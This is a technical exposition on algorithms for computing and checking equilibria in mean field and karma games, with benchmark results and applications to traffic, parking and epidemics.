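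A program can compute V by applying the recursion V = R + αPV repeatedly instead of solving the equations directly. Each sweep takes T·X² multiplications and multiplies the error by at most α. With α = 0.9, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes 132 sweeps, or 10.6 million multiplications, twice as many as the direct solution. In larger games, sweeps take less computation than the direct solution because the work grows with X² instead of X³. Starting from the previous iteration's V also saves many sweeps.

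Doubling the number of balances and bids makes each iteration take about eight times as much computation. Adding a second kind of token with its own 100 balances increases the computation far more, because each type then has 20,000 states. At that size, the transition table takes up about 320 gigabytes, and solving for V takes 5.3 trillion multiplications.

Many games have structure that reduces these numbers. If each action can lead to only B states, the table needs T·X·A·B entries. In *Fair Money*, Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024), who developed the Python package discussed earlier, define the transition probabilities of a karma game as products of separate factors for balances and urgency. In the example, the balance factor has 505,000 entries and the urgency factor has 16, compared with 4 million for the combined table.

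### Policies by state, or mixtures of whole policies

The loop stores one probability for each state and affordable bid, or 10,100 numbers per type. A population of fixed plans instead needs a share for every deterministic policy, and there are A^X of these. With A = 100 bids in each of X = 200 states, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ policies per type. Excluding unaffordable bids reduces this to about 10³¹⁶.

An equilibrium may use only a few of these plans. In the token game, two are enough. The difficulty is finding the right ones without listing every plan. Fictitious play, described below, does this by adding one plan per round.

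A mixture of plans is easy to convert into a policy. For each state, the program divides the share of the population taking each action there by the share in that state. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) uses this conversion and notes that it leaves behaviour in empty states undetermined. The program has to work out the best actions for those states separately.

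### Rare states, patient agents and slow mixing

The loop updates the policy in every state at the same rate, so rarely visited states cause no special difficulty there, but they are a serious problem for programs that estimate action values from simulated play. If a state holds one agent in a million, trying each of 100 bids there 100 times takes about 10 billion agent-periods.

Computing V takes more sweeps when the discount factor α is near 1. It takes 132 sweeps at α = 0.9, 1,375 at 0.99 and 13,809 at 0.999. Solving the equations directly takes the same time for any α, but an error in the immediate payoffs can still grow by a factor of 1/(1 − α) in V.

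Greater patience (a higher α) also weakens the guarantee that the infinite game's equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium in a finite population. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) shows that if one period of play never moves two population distributions further apart, a player in an N-player game can gain at most a constant times 1/((1 − α)³√N) by leaving the infinite game's equilibrium policy. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound 1,000 times larger, and offsetting the increase takes a million times as many players.

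Without that condition, the approximation can be much worse. Yardim and colleagues constructed a six-state game in which small random imbalances between two halves of the population keep growing. The possible gain in this game shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/α)). At α = 0.9, halving this lower bound takes 96 times as many players, compared with 4 times for a bound proportional to 1/√N.

The state distribution may also settle slowly. Suppose that in each period a balance rises by one token with probability 0.25 and falls by one with probability 0.25, unless the move would take it out of range. With 10 possible balances, the slowest-decaying deviation from the stationary distribution halves every 28 periods. With 100 balances, halving takes 2,800 periods, or 14,000 iterations at the package's recommended step of 0.20.

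A program can avoid this wait by solving directly for the stationary distribution of the current P, which takes about as much work as solving for V. But if P depends on the distribution, the solution is only the next guess. In a karma game it may also have the wrong average balance, because P reflects the payments agents made under the old distribution.

### Cutting off unlimited balances

Karma balances have no natural upper limit, but a program has to set one. A limit that is too low changes the game, because agents who reach it cannot save any more and so have a reason to spend. The program also needs a rule for payments that would take an agent above the limit. As a rough guide, if balances follow a geometric distribution with an average of 6, then 2.5 per cent of agents hold 24 tokens or more, and 0.2 per cent hold 40 or more. Raising the limit by 15 tokens reduces the share of agents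 above it by a factor of ten.

Riehl and colleagues start with small sets and enlarge them during the run. They recommend starting with as many bids as the average balance, and four times as many balances. Each iteration begins with two tests:

- If the probabilities of the highest bid, added up over all types, urgency levels and balances, exceed a threshold, the program adds more bids.
- If the four highest balances together hold more than a threshold share of the population, it adds more balances.

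In the second test, the distribution has room to spread. Riehl and colleagues found that convergence slows markedly once the distribution reaches the boundary, though they give no timings. The first test does not account for how many agents hold each balance, so behaviour in nearly empty states can also enlarge the set of bids.

In their example, the average balance is 6 tokens and the discount factor is 0.8. Agents meet in pairs, and the higher bidder gets the resource and pays its bid to the other. An agent that goes without the resource incurs a cost of 0 or 3, depending on its urgency. They recommend starting such a run with 24 balances and 6 bids. After 1,000 iterations, these sets had grown to about 40 balances and 11 bids. Almost no agent held more than 20 tokens, and urgent agents bid at most 9. The final transition table had about 70,000 entries, whereas fixed sets of 100 balances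 and 100 bids would have required 4 million.

A newly added bid starts with probability zero, so under the replicator the program has to give it a small positive probability. New balances also need a starting policy, and the policy at the previous highest balance is a natural choice.

### Very many actions and choice paralysis

If agents bid money instead of whole tokens, the possible bids form a continuum, and the program has to choose a grid. *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games* examines whether a fine enough grid gives the right answer. It covers static games whose strategies form a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, and compares the exact dynamic with approximations that use n strategies. Its theorems place three conditions on the rate at which agents switch from one strategy to another:

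- The rate has an upper limit.
- A small change in either strategy changes the rate at most proportionally.
- A small change in the population's distribution also changes it at most proportionally.

If the starting distributions converge as n grows, the approximations follow the exact path more and more closely over any fixed period. This does not guarantee that they end up near the exact path's limit. To ensure that, the paper adds a condition called choice mobility, which requires all the approximations to get close to their own limits by the same time, whatever the number of strategies. Choice paralysis is the failure of this condition.

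The replicator, BNN and Smith rules all meet the three conditions in typical games. The theorems assume that agents draw the strategies they consider from a fixed distribution. Under the replicator rule, agents draw from the current population instead, so extra continuity assumptions are needed. The paper gives a worked example of paralysis only for the replicator.

In that example, the payoff to a strategy is minus the share of agents using it. Suppose half of the n strategies have a share of 1.5/n each and the other half have 0.5/n each. Under the replicator, the shares of the overused strategies shrink by 2.5 per cent per time unit when n is 10, but by only 0.025 per cent when n is 1,000. With any finite number of strategies, the shares eventually converge to equality. With a continuum and a smooth starting distribution, each single strategy has a share of zero, so all payoffs are equal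 and the distribution doesn't change. These payoffs change too abruptly to meet the three conditions, but the paper argues that a smoothed version also slows down.

The slowdown does little harm here if the aim is to compute an equilibrium. With 1,000 strategies, the best one's payoff is only 0.00075 above the average. In the continuum, the distribution that is "stuck" is already an equilibrium, because all strategies have the same payoff. Agents move slowly because they have little to gain, and a program can compensate by raising η in proportion to n. The result concerns games with many actions and no personal states, so it does not show that many states cause paralysis.

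### Some games are hard for every method

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The hardest problems in the class are called PPAD-complete. A fast algorithm for any of these would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

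Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) recounts that allowing an error that shrinks polynomially with the number of actions does not make the problem easier. In general, equilibria cannot be computed exactly, because some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only one equilibrium, and all its probabilities are irrational.

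Yardim and colleagues proved that three problems about mean field games are also PPAD-complete:

1. Finding a nearly stationary distribution for a fixed policy, when transition probabilities depend on the distribution. This is hard even for some constant tolerance, divided by the number of states.
2. Finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with only two periods, even if the population does not affect the transitions.
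3. Solving such a two-period game when payoffs are linear in the distribution. Here the required accuracy is part of the problem, so an algorithm that is fast at moderate accuracy may still exist.

In the first result, agents make no decisions. In the proof, each state represents a gate in a circuit, and the share of agents in that state encodes the gate's output. The distribution is stationary only if every gate's output is correct for its inputs.

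For the third, Yardim and colleagues turn a two-player game into a population game. Half the agents start as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first period, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's actions. In the second period, it receives the payoff of that action against the mix of actions chosen by the other half. If both players have ten actions, 22 states are enough.

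Therefore, no update rule, optimisation method or learning algorithm can guarantee a good approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for all these games, unless every problem in PPAD can also be solved in polynomial time. But the theorems concern the worst case, and particular classes of games can be much easier. For instance, the two-period problem becomes tractable if the population does not affect transitions and crowding always lowers payoffs. Checking a proposed equilibrium is also easy, because it only requires multiplying by P once and solving a single agent's decision problem.

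### Damped fixed-point iteration and fictitious play

Plain fixed-point iteration, which jumps to the best response, alternated forever in the token game. The damped version keeps a running average of the population's distribution. In each round, it computes the best policy against this average, finds the stationary distribution that policy produces, and mixes that distribution into the average with weight λ. In fictitious play, λ is 1/(k + 1) in round k, so all rounds count equally.

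Payoffs in the token game depend on how many agents drive, so the average has to record actions as well as states. Starting with everybody holding a token and nobody driving, fictitious play goes as follows:

| Round | Best policy against the previous average | Average share on the road | Average share with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Always drive | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | Always drive | 0.222 | 0.556 |
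| 3 | Always drive | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After three rounds, the average is the mixed equilibrium described earlier, with three quarters of the population driving regularly. The program does not detect this and continues, but the average share on the road stays within 0.25/k of the equilibrium value. With a constant λ of 0.1, that share keeps moving between 0.225 and 0.258.

In potential games, fictitious play is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of its objective and moves part of the way towards the result. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) reviews results for mean field games, including some without a potential, in which giving the new best response a weight of p/(k + p) at step k makes the error fall at least as fast as a constant times k^(−p). A larger p does not help in the token game, because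 the best policy switches abruptly between driving and waiting, which makes the size of the oscillation proportional to the weight.

Each round of fictitious play solves the agent's whole decision problem, which usually takes several linear solves, while the loop needs only one. Fictitious play is a good choice when exact best responses can be computed in reasonable time, because it needs no step size and works even when the best policy changes abruptly.

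Plain iteration always converges if the response to any change in the distribution is smaller than the change itself. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that no interesting game with finitely many states and actions meets this condition. It demonstrates convergence in a game where the penalty for switching is so large that staying put is always best.

### Online mirror descent

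Online mirror descent uses the multiplicative weights update from earlier, but moves straight to the stationary distribution of each new policy instead of taking a small step towards it. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) describes the classic form of the method before adapting it to deep learning.

In the token game with a step size of 5, the probability of driving starts at 0.2 and is 0.557, 0.522 and 0.507 after the first three rounds. Such a large step works because the distribution always matches the policy. Each round requires one linear solve for V and one for the distribution, without computing a best response. However, as with the replicator, an action with a large accumulated deficit takes a long time to return.

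### A benchmark from 2026

*Bench-MFG* is a collection of test games for stationary mean field games and describes itself as the first benchmark for the field. It includes hand-built games and also generates random ones. The scores below show the most an agent could gain by leaving the computed policy, averaged over ten random games of each kind. Lower scores are better. The letters show whether the population's effect is added (A) or multiplied (M), first in the transition probabilities and then in the payoffs.

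| Method | 5 states, A/M | 5 states, M/M | 25 states, A/A | 25 states, M/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fixed point | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Damped fixed point | 1.45 | 0.040 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Softmax policy iteration | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

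Softmax policy iteration jumps straight to a logit target, so smoothing error can remain even if the iteration converges. The particle swarm keeps 200 candidate policies and moves them towards those with the best scores. It does well when a policy has 20 free parameters, as in the games with 5 states and 5 actions, but poorly when a policy has 225, as with 25 states and 10 actions.

In another test with up to 400 states and 6 actions, fictitious play and both plain and damped fixed-point iteration kept the average gain below 0.001. Most methods took around three minutes on a graphics processor, and fictitious play took about four and a half. The particle swarm took seven minutes and left a gain of 5.3.

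These results do not show that large games are easy. The generator draws the effects of different states on transitions at random, with positive and negative signs equally likely, so many of them cancel out. If agents spread evenly over X states, the typical combined effect is proportional to 1/√X, so it is about nine times smaller with 400 states than with 5. The larger games are probably closer to ordinary decision problems in which other agents hardly matter, unlike a karma auction, where the other agents' bids matter however many balances there are.

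The scores also varied widely between games. Plain fixed point averaged 1.65 in the first column with a standard deviation of 3.30, so a few difficult games may have determined the ranking. On the hand-built games, online mirror descent often did well, especially when the games were cyclic, but Magnino and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings. Fictitious play converged even in some games where no theorem guarantees convergence. In a game with two beach bars where agents prefer to be near others, online mirror descent and the particle swarm found different equilibria.

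The benchmark does not include Smith, BNN or projection, so it does not compare them directly with the loop. Its payoffs depend on agents' states, not their actions, which excludes auctions unless the bid becomes part of the state. Magnino and colleagues advise trying plain fixed-point iteration first, since a more sophisticated method is needlessly complex if plain iteration works within a few rounds.

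### Equilibrium as an optimisation problem

A different approach looks for the policy, distribution and values all at once. Let y(x, a) be the share of the population that is in state x and takes action a. Let v(x) be a number for each state that satisfies

v(x) ≥ r(x, a) + α Σ p(x⁺ | x, a) v(x⁺) for every action a.

Any such v is an upper limit on what an agent can earn from each state. The slack z(x, a) is the left side minus the right. If y is stationary and Σ y(x, a) z(x, a) = 0, every action in use has zero slack. Agents in occupied states then earn exactly v, so no other policy could earn them more.

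For a single decision-maker, p and r are fixed and this is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. Guo and Laurière base optimisation methods for mean field games on the same formulation. In a game, p and r can depend on y, so the problem is no longer linear. Software can instead minimise the sum of y times z plus a penalty for any departure from stationarity. The minimum is 0, so a search that ends at a higher value has not found an equilibrium.

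In the token game, when the road is empty, y = 1 for holders who wait. The smallest permitted v for a token is 3.79, the value of driving at every chance. Waiting then has a slack of 3.79 − 0.9 × 3.79 = 0.379, so the sum is 0.379 instead of 0. Dividing by 1 − α gives 3.79, the full amount an agent could gain by deviating. Guo and Laurière prove the corresponding identity for finite-horizon decision problems, where the gap between the upper limit and the payoff received equals the total slack of the actions taken.

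An optimiser is not an uncoupled rule, so it is worth trying when the loop cycles, but it may get stuck at a local minimum where the objective is above zero. Yardim and colleagues note that one such method from 2022 converges only if it starts close enough to a solution, and that its guarantee requires smooth dynamics. It is therefore sensible to run the loop or fictitious play first and then refine the result with the optimiser.

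### Learning from samples

All these methods need the transition probabilities and payoffs. If only a simulator or recorded play is available, or if the tables are too large to store, a program can estimate action values from samples. A neural network can then replace the table of values or policies and apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

The theoretical guarantees for stationary games are restrictive. Most results that Yardim and colleagues list assume that the population's movement under a fixed policy is a contraction and that the method adds regularisation, which shifts the answer. A 2022 result requires on the order of ε^(−4A) samples for an error of ε with A actions. For ε = 0.1, this is 10⁸ samples with two actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ with 100. A 2023 method reduced the requirement to the order of ε^(−2), so the exponent no longer depends on the number of actions.

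Magnino and colleagues ran a small comparison on a beach game with seven positions, where agents want to be near a bar but dislike crowds. They used fictitious play and computed best responses either exactly or with one of two standard deep learning methods, PPO and DQN. All three versions ended with similar scores, though they differed in how they reached them and how much their runs varied. The two learning methods could find a response without the exact model, but calculating the scores still required it.

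## Computed equilibria in token economies and epidemics, and how to check a result

Many published studies use this method to analyze karma economies, where people earn tokens by letting others use a shared resource and cannot buy or sell the tokens for money. Agents in a karma economy choose how many tokens to bid, whereas every trip in the token game took one token.

### A karma auction as a dynamic population game

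*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* studies a game in which random pairs of agents from a large population compete for a resource that only one can have, such as the nearest free driver on a ride-hailing platform. Both submit sealed bids, the higher bidder gets the resource, and a coin toss settles ties.

- An agent's state consists of its urgency u and its karma balance k. Urgency changes at random, whatever the agent does.
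- An action is a whole-number bid between 0 and k.
- The immediate payoff is 0 for the winner and −u for the loser.
- The next balance depends on the payment rule. Under "pay bid to peer", the winner pays its bid to the loser. Under "pay bid to society", the bid goes into a pool that the system shares out equally among all agents.

Karma appears nowhere in the payoffs. It is worth something only because it buys access later, and the action values have to capture this. They depend on the rest of the population only through the distribution of bids. The share of agents who bid b is

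ν(b) = Σ d(u, k) π(b | u, k), with the sum running over all urgencies and balances.

The program uses ν to compute the probability of winning with each bid and the probability of each next balance, then calculates V and Q from these as usual.

Suppose that 50 per cent of agents bid 0, 30 per cent bid 1 and 20 per cent bid 2. A bid of 1 beats everybody who bids 0 and wins half of the ties with others who bid 1, so it wins with probability 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Under pay bid to peer, the agent then pays 0.65 tokens on average. It receives 0.15 from ties that it loses and 0.4 from opponents who bid 2, so its balance falls by 0.10. The other entries follow in the same way:

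| Bid | Chance of winning | Change in balance, pay to peer | Change in balance, pay to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | +0.70 | +0.555 |
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.095 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −1.60 | −1.245 |

The changes in each column add up to zero when weighted by the share of agents making each bid, so total karma stays constant.

Suppose each extra token adds the same amount w to an agent's discounted future payoff. Under pay bid to peer, a bid of 1 is better than 0 if the agent's urgency u is above 2w, and a bid of 2 is better than 1 if u is above 6w. With w = 1, an agent with an urgency of 1 bids nothing and one with an urgency of 10 bids 2. With w = 2, the urgent agent bids only 1. Under pay bid to society, the thresholds fall to about 1.6w and 4.6w because the loser no longer receives the opponent's bid. In the full game, the value of another token varies with the agent's urgency and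 balance, so the program needs V for every state.

Karma balances have no upper limit, so the existence proof for finite games does not apply directly. *A self-contained karma economy* extends the proof by fixing the average balance. With an average of 10, at most a tenth of the agents can hold 100 tokens or more, and at most a hundredth can hold 1,000 or more. This limit on large balances is enough to apply an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

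### What the computed equilibrium looks like

In the main example, agents usually have an urgency of 1 and occasionally one of 10. Two states have low urgency, an ordinary one and a warning state that usually leads to high urgency, like the day before a flight. The average balance is 10, the discount factor is 0.98, winners pay society, and the greediness λ is 1,000.

At the computed equilibrium, agents save much of their karma and bid more when their urgency is high. Those in the warning state with a low balance bid nothing, to save karma for when they need it. As a result, highly urgent agents tend to hold more karma than others.

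The benchmark for efficiency is a dictator who knows every agent's urgency and always serves the more urgent one. For example, if agents have an urgency of 10 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, the average loss per agent per contest is 0.95 with a coin toss and 0.545 with the dictator. For patient agents, both payment rules came close to the dictator's efficiency and spread access much more evenly.

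The discount factor has a large effect on the result. Agents who ignore the future bid everything they have. Under pay bid to peer, all the karma then ends up with one agent at a time, and the allocation among the rest is random. Equilibria with discount factors just above 0 were hard to compute under this rule, so the published curve resumes at 0.15. Agents who do not discount at all (α = 1) bid 1 when highly urgent and 0 otherwise. Many urgent agents then have no karma left, and access becomes much less even. The formula for V fails when α = 1, so this case uses the average payoff per period.

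### Patient and impatient agents

In another run, half the agents had a discount factor of 0.7 and half had 0.99. The patient agents bid slightly less, accumulated considerably more karma, and got the resource a little more often.

When winners pay society, every agent receives the same average income. In a stationary state, each type also spends what it receives, so the type that pays less per win must win more often.

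A tax of 0.005k² per period on an agent holding k tokens, with the revenue shared equally among all agents, evened out access. An agent with 10 tokens owes 0.5 and one with 20 owes 2, so the tax discourages hoarding and moves karma from patient agents to impatient ones.

The same argument applies to agents who are urgent more often. In one test, 90 per cent of the population was highly urgent a tenth of the time, and the other 10 per cent was highly urgent half the time. The second group won 43.6 per cent of its contests, compared with 50.7 per cent for the first, because its members had the same income but paid more for each win. The dictator would have given the second group 68 per cent. Whether this makes karma fairer depends on whether an urgency of 10 means the same for everyone, which the model does not specify.

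### Karma compared with a toll

Riehl and colleagues compared karma with money in a model of traffic from New Jersey to Manhattan. The Holland Tunnel is closed, and 10,000 vehicles an hour choose between the Lincoln Tunnel, which is faster until it fills up, and the George Washington Bridge, which is free. Each driver has one of ten urgency levels, and at level n an hour of delay costs n times the driver's hourly wage. In the karma version, drivers bid in pairs, and the winner must also meet a minimum bid.

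Riehl and colleagues looked for the toll and the minimum bid that would minimise total travel time:

| | No price | Toll of $18.42 | Minimum bid of 5.36 karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the tunnel | 61.7% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Average travel time (minutes) | 45.0 | 40.75 | 40.75 |
| Lowest earners using the tunnel | – | about 20% | 39.8% |
| Highest earners using the tunnel | – | about 95% | 39.8% |
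| Average urgency in the tunnel | – | 2.14 | 2.32 |
| Average cost per driver | $89.03 | $81.83 | $81.20 |

If bids are whole numbers, as in the package's model, the system would have to alternate between minimum bids of 5 and 6 to get close to 5.36.

Karma removes the link between income and access to the tunnel, and raises the average urgency of trips through it. But only about three quarters of the few people with very high urgency get in, compared with nearly all under the toll.

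The two systems have similar average costs in the last row only because the toll figure includes $7.33 per driver that goes to the city. If the city returned this money to drivers, their average cost would be $74.50, well below the cost under karma. The toll does better because the drivers who use the tunnel are those whose time is worth most in dollars. Access under karma doesn't depend on wages, so karma can't match the toll on a measure that values time by wages.

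### Two resources with separate tokens

*To Travel Quickly or to Park Conveniently* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2024) added a second resource. Commuters first use a highway and then look for parking, and each resource has its own karma account. The highway has priority places for 18.75 per cent of the population and the car park has them for 20 per cent. Everybody else may face congestion. Suburban commuters, half the population, need both resources every day, while city commuters need the highway on only half of the days. Urgency is 1 with probability 0.75 and 9 with probability 0.25.

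Each account holds 8 tokens on average and at most 24, which gives 625 pairs of balances. With three urgency levels and two resources, the model has up to 3,750 states for each type of commuter.

The study varied who receives the karma that winners pay, and whether commuters can use karma from one account to bid for the other resource. The percentages are gains in average payoff over a system without priority places:

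| Who receives the payments | Exchange between accounts | Suburban | City | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users only | None | 22.0% | 25.0% | −0.308 |
| Active users only | One for one | 21.7% | 24.8% | −0.318 |
| Everybody | None | 19.3% | 26.9% | −0.336 |
| Everybody | One for one | 20.1% | 31.2% | −0.243 |

Nash welfare averages the logarithms of the two types' gains in payoff. Multiplying one type's payoffs by a constant therefore doesn't change the ranking of the designs, so we can rank them without deciding whether a minute is worth more to the suburban type than to the city type.

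The simplest design, with payments to everybody and one-for-one exchange, did best. When only active users receive payments, exchange makes both types slightly worse off. City commuters who do not need the highway drive on it to collect karma to spend on parking, which adds to congestion.

Exchange rates of 3 to 2 brought no clear benefit, and one of them did worse than no exchange. In principle, a different rate should change little, because commuters can adjust their bids to offset it. Elokda and colleagues suspect the remaining differences came from rounding karma to whole numbers and from the limit of 24 tokens. Repeating the runs with a higher limit would help test this explanation.

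### The update rule behind these results

Elokda and colleagues report that the karma studies they review, including the one with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.99, all used smoothed best response. Riehl and colleagues also used it, and the two-resource study used the same algorithm as the single-resource study. None of the equilibria above were computed with the replicator, BNN, Smith or projection rules, so these results don't show how well those rules work on karma games.

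### Epidemics, where the path matters too

In an epidemic model, the state is an agent's infection status, and the actions may include getting tested or vaccinated. Researchers use the two coupled equations to compute equilibria and also to forecast the peak of an outbreak, which comes before the system settles.

Elokda and colleagues give an example from a 2023 study by Ashish Hota and others, in which peak infections rose when vaccines became cheaper but supply stayed the same. More people without symptoms tried to get vaccinated instead of tested, and many failed because there were not enough doses. Presumably, with fewer tests, more infected people did not know they could infect others.

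Forecasting with the equations requires more justification than computing an equilibrium with them. The policy rate η, the update rule and the starting point affect how a run reaches an equilibrium, but we can check the result without using any of them. A forecast depends on all three and on the assumption that agents expect current conditions to last.

In a standard epidemic model where recovery brings immunity, the speed of adjustment, η, can greatly affect the peak of infections. Suppose each infected person initially infects two others. If nobody changes behaviour in time, infections peak at 15.3 per cent of the population. If everybody cuts their contacts by a quarter from the start, each case initially leads to 1.5 others, and the peak is 6.3 per cent. Both outbreaks end with no infections and no reason for precautions, so a value of η chosen to make a program converge quickly cannot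 be used to predict the peak.

To support a forecast, researchers would need data on how quickly people change their behaviour and what they expect. Without such data, they can at least test whether a conclusion holds for several rules and a wide range of η. The direction of the vaccine effect might hold even if the predicted height of the peak does not.

### Exploitability: solving one agent's problem exactly

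A computed equilibrium can be tested directly. The first check fixes the social state, so that p and r become ordinary tables, and solves the decision problem of a single agent:

V*(x) = maxₐ [r(x, a) + α Σ p(x⁺ | x, a) V*(x⁺)], with the sum running over all next states x⁺.

Policy iteration, starting from the computed policy, usually finds V* in a few rounds. Exploitability is the largest value of V*(x) − V(x) over all states. The average of this difference, weighted by d, is also informative, since the largest difference may occur in a state that hardly anyone occupies.

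In the token game with π = 0.25 and d = 0.667, a trip is worth 0.333, and holding a token is worth 0.591 under the current policy. An agent who drove at every chance would get 1.264, so exploitability is 0.673. The largest one-step lead is only 0.178, and dividing it by 1 − α gives an upper limit of 1.78 on exploitability. Both figures are far from 0.673, so the exact calculation is much more informative.

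Whether a gain is small depends on the game's payoffs. In the karma example with α = 0.98, smoothing with λ = 1,000 leaves a gain of at most 0.23 for an agent with 100 possible bids. If the average cost is 0.545 per contest, the discounted total is about 27, so the gain from smoothing is less than 1 per cent of the total. A gain above 0.23 means that the run has not settled or the program has an error.

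Riehl and colleagues used a weaker check, comparing their final policy with the smoothed best response. That comparison covers one-step deviations and does not measure how much an agent could still gain.

### The stationarity error

Exploitability can be zero while the state distribution is still changing, as in the earlier case where 90 per cent of agents held tokens. The second check is therefore the sum of the absolute values of the net flows, dP − d.

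A small sum does not always mean that d is close to stationary. In the earlier example, where balances drift at random between 0 and 99, the slowest deviation halves every 2,800 periods. A sum of 0.0001 could then mean that a fifth of the agents are in the wrong state. It is safer to fix the policy, solve for the distribution that it keeps constant, and compare this with d. If P depends on the distribution, the program has to repeat the calculation until P and the distribution agree. It should then recalculate exploitability at the corrected distribution, because payoffs may have changed.

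In karma games, the program should also recheck the average balance and the share of agents near the highest permitted balance.

### Restarts and a second rule

A social state that passes both checks is an equilibrium to within the measured errors, but there may be other equilibria. The usual way to look for them is to restart the computation from different policies and distributions. In a karma game, each restart keeps the same average balance.

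In the coordination game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, a third of evenly spread starting points lead to the equilibrium in which everyone takes the first action. Ten random starts all miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of starting points lead to an equilibrium, ten starts all miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and finding it with 95 per cent probability takes 299 starts. Restarts almost never find unstable equilibria, such as the mixed one in this game.

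Two runs can also end with different policies that describe the same behaviour. The policies may differ, without affecting anyone, in states that nobody occupies or where several actions are equally good. Comparing the distributions of states and actions avoids counting such cases as separate equilibria.

Next, the program can continue from the computed point with another rule. Smith is a good choice after smoothed best response because it has no smoothing error. In the version of the token game where a trip is worth 1 − 5m, continuing with Smith moves π from the logit value of 0.380 (with λ = 10) to the exact value of 0.333.

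If the second rule moves far away and the first run's result has large exploitability, the first run had not found an equilibrium. If the exploitability is close to zero, the equilibrium may be unstable under the second rule, as the equilibrium of mismatching pennies is under Smith. The two rules can agree even when the payoffs or transition probabilities are wrong, since both use the same tables.

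### Simulation with finitely many agents

A simulation with individual agents uses separate code and drops the assumption of a continuum. *A self-contained karma economy* reports simulations of 200 agents with 1,000 contests each, repeated ten times. These were necessary to measure how evenly access was spread, because d and π give each type's average rate of access but not how individual agents' luck varies over a given period. Riehl and colleagues also simulated 200 agents and found a distribution of balances similar in shape to the computed one.

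The 1/√N error in Grassi's thesis of June 2026 comes from random variation in a finite population, as the token game shows. At equilibrium each agent drives with probability 0.25, independently of the others, so the share of agents driving varies from period to period with a standard deviation of 0.433/√N. An agent in a finite population also adds to the traffic it encounters, which lowers the expected value of a trip from 0 to −3/N.

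| Agents | Standard deviation of the share on the road | Expected value of a trip | Gain from never driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.031 | −0.015 | 0.038 |
| 20,000 | 0.0031 | −0.00015 | 0.0004 |

With 100 times as many agents, random fluctuations are ten times smaller, but the incentive to deviate is 100 times smaller. The incentive shrinks faster here because payoffs are linear in the share on the road, so the fluctuations cancel out on average. It may shrink more slowly in other games, like the six-state game that Yardim and colleagues constructed.

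A simulation can test whether the computed policy is optimal if one agent uses the best policy from the exploitability calculation while the others follow the computed one. That agent's extra payoff, averaged over many runs, should be close to the calculated gain. A simulation in which every agent follows the computed policy does not test optimality.

### How people played a karma game

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the prediction on 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played in 20 groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each player started with 9 units of karma and could hold at most 18. In every round the computer paired players at random, and the higher bidder in each pair scored points equal to their urgency. The system shared the winning bids among the whole group. Players knew their own urgency and balance but not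 their opponent's.

The experiment compared two patterns of urgency and two ways of bidding, with 100 people in each of the four combinations. High urgency was worth 5 points and occurred with probability 0.5 in one pattern, and was worth 9 points and occurred with probability 0.25 in the other. Low urgency was worth 1 point in both. Some players could bid any amount up to their balance, and the others chose between two bids that depended on their balance.

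Both urgency patterns average 3 points, so random allocation would give a player an average of 75 points over 50 rounds. Always serving the more urgent player would give 100 points in the first pattern and 112.5 in the second.

About 90 per cent of participants did better than under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped taking part. The overall gains were smaller than the equilibrium predicts. The most common departure from equilibrium was bidding too much when urgency was low. Players whose bids differed from the equilibrium policy by an average of one unit still got close to the predicted benefit, and those with average differences of up to 3 or 4 units still did better than under random allocation. Because players chose their own bids, this does not measure exactly how much a mistake reduces a player's benefit, but it suggests that the benefits of karma don't depend on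 precise equilibrium play.

The distributions of balances and bids varied over time about as much as they would if everybody followed the equilibrium policy. The groups were therefore close to stationary, even though many players were not bidding optimally. In the game, karma becomes worthless after round 50, whereas the equilibrium assumes that play continues forever, and this difference could affect bids.

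Elokda and colleagues found no significant differences between the four combinations. They found weak evidence that people gained most when high urgency was rare but severe and there were only two bids to choose from.
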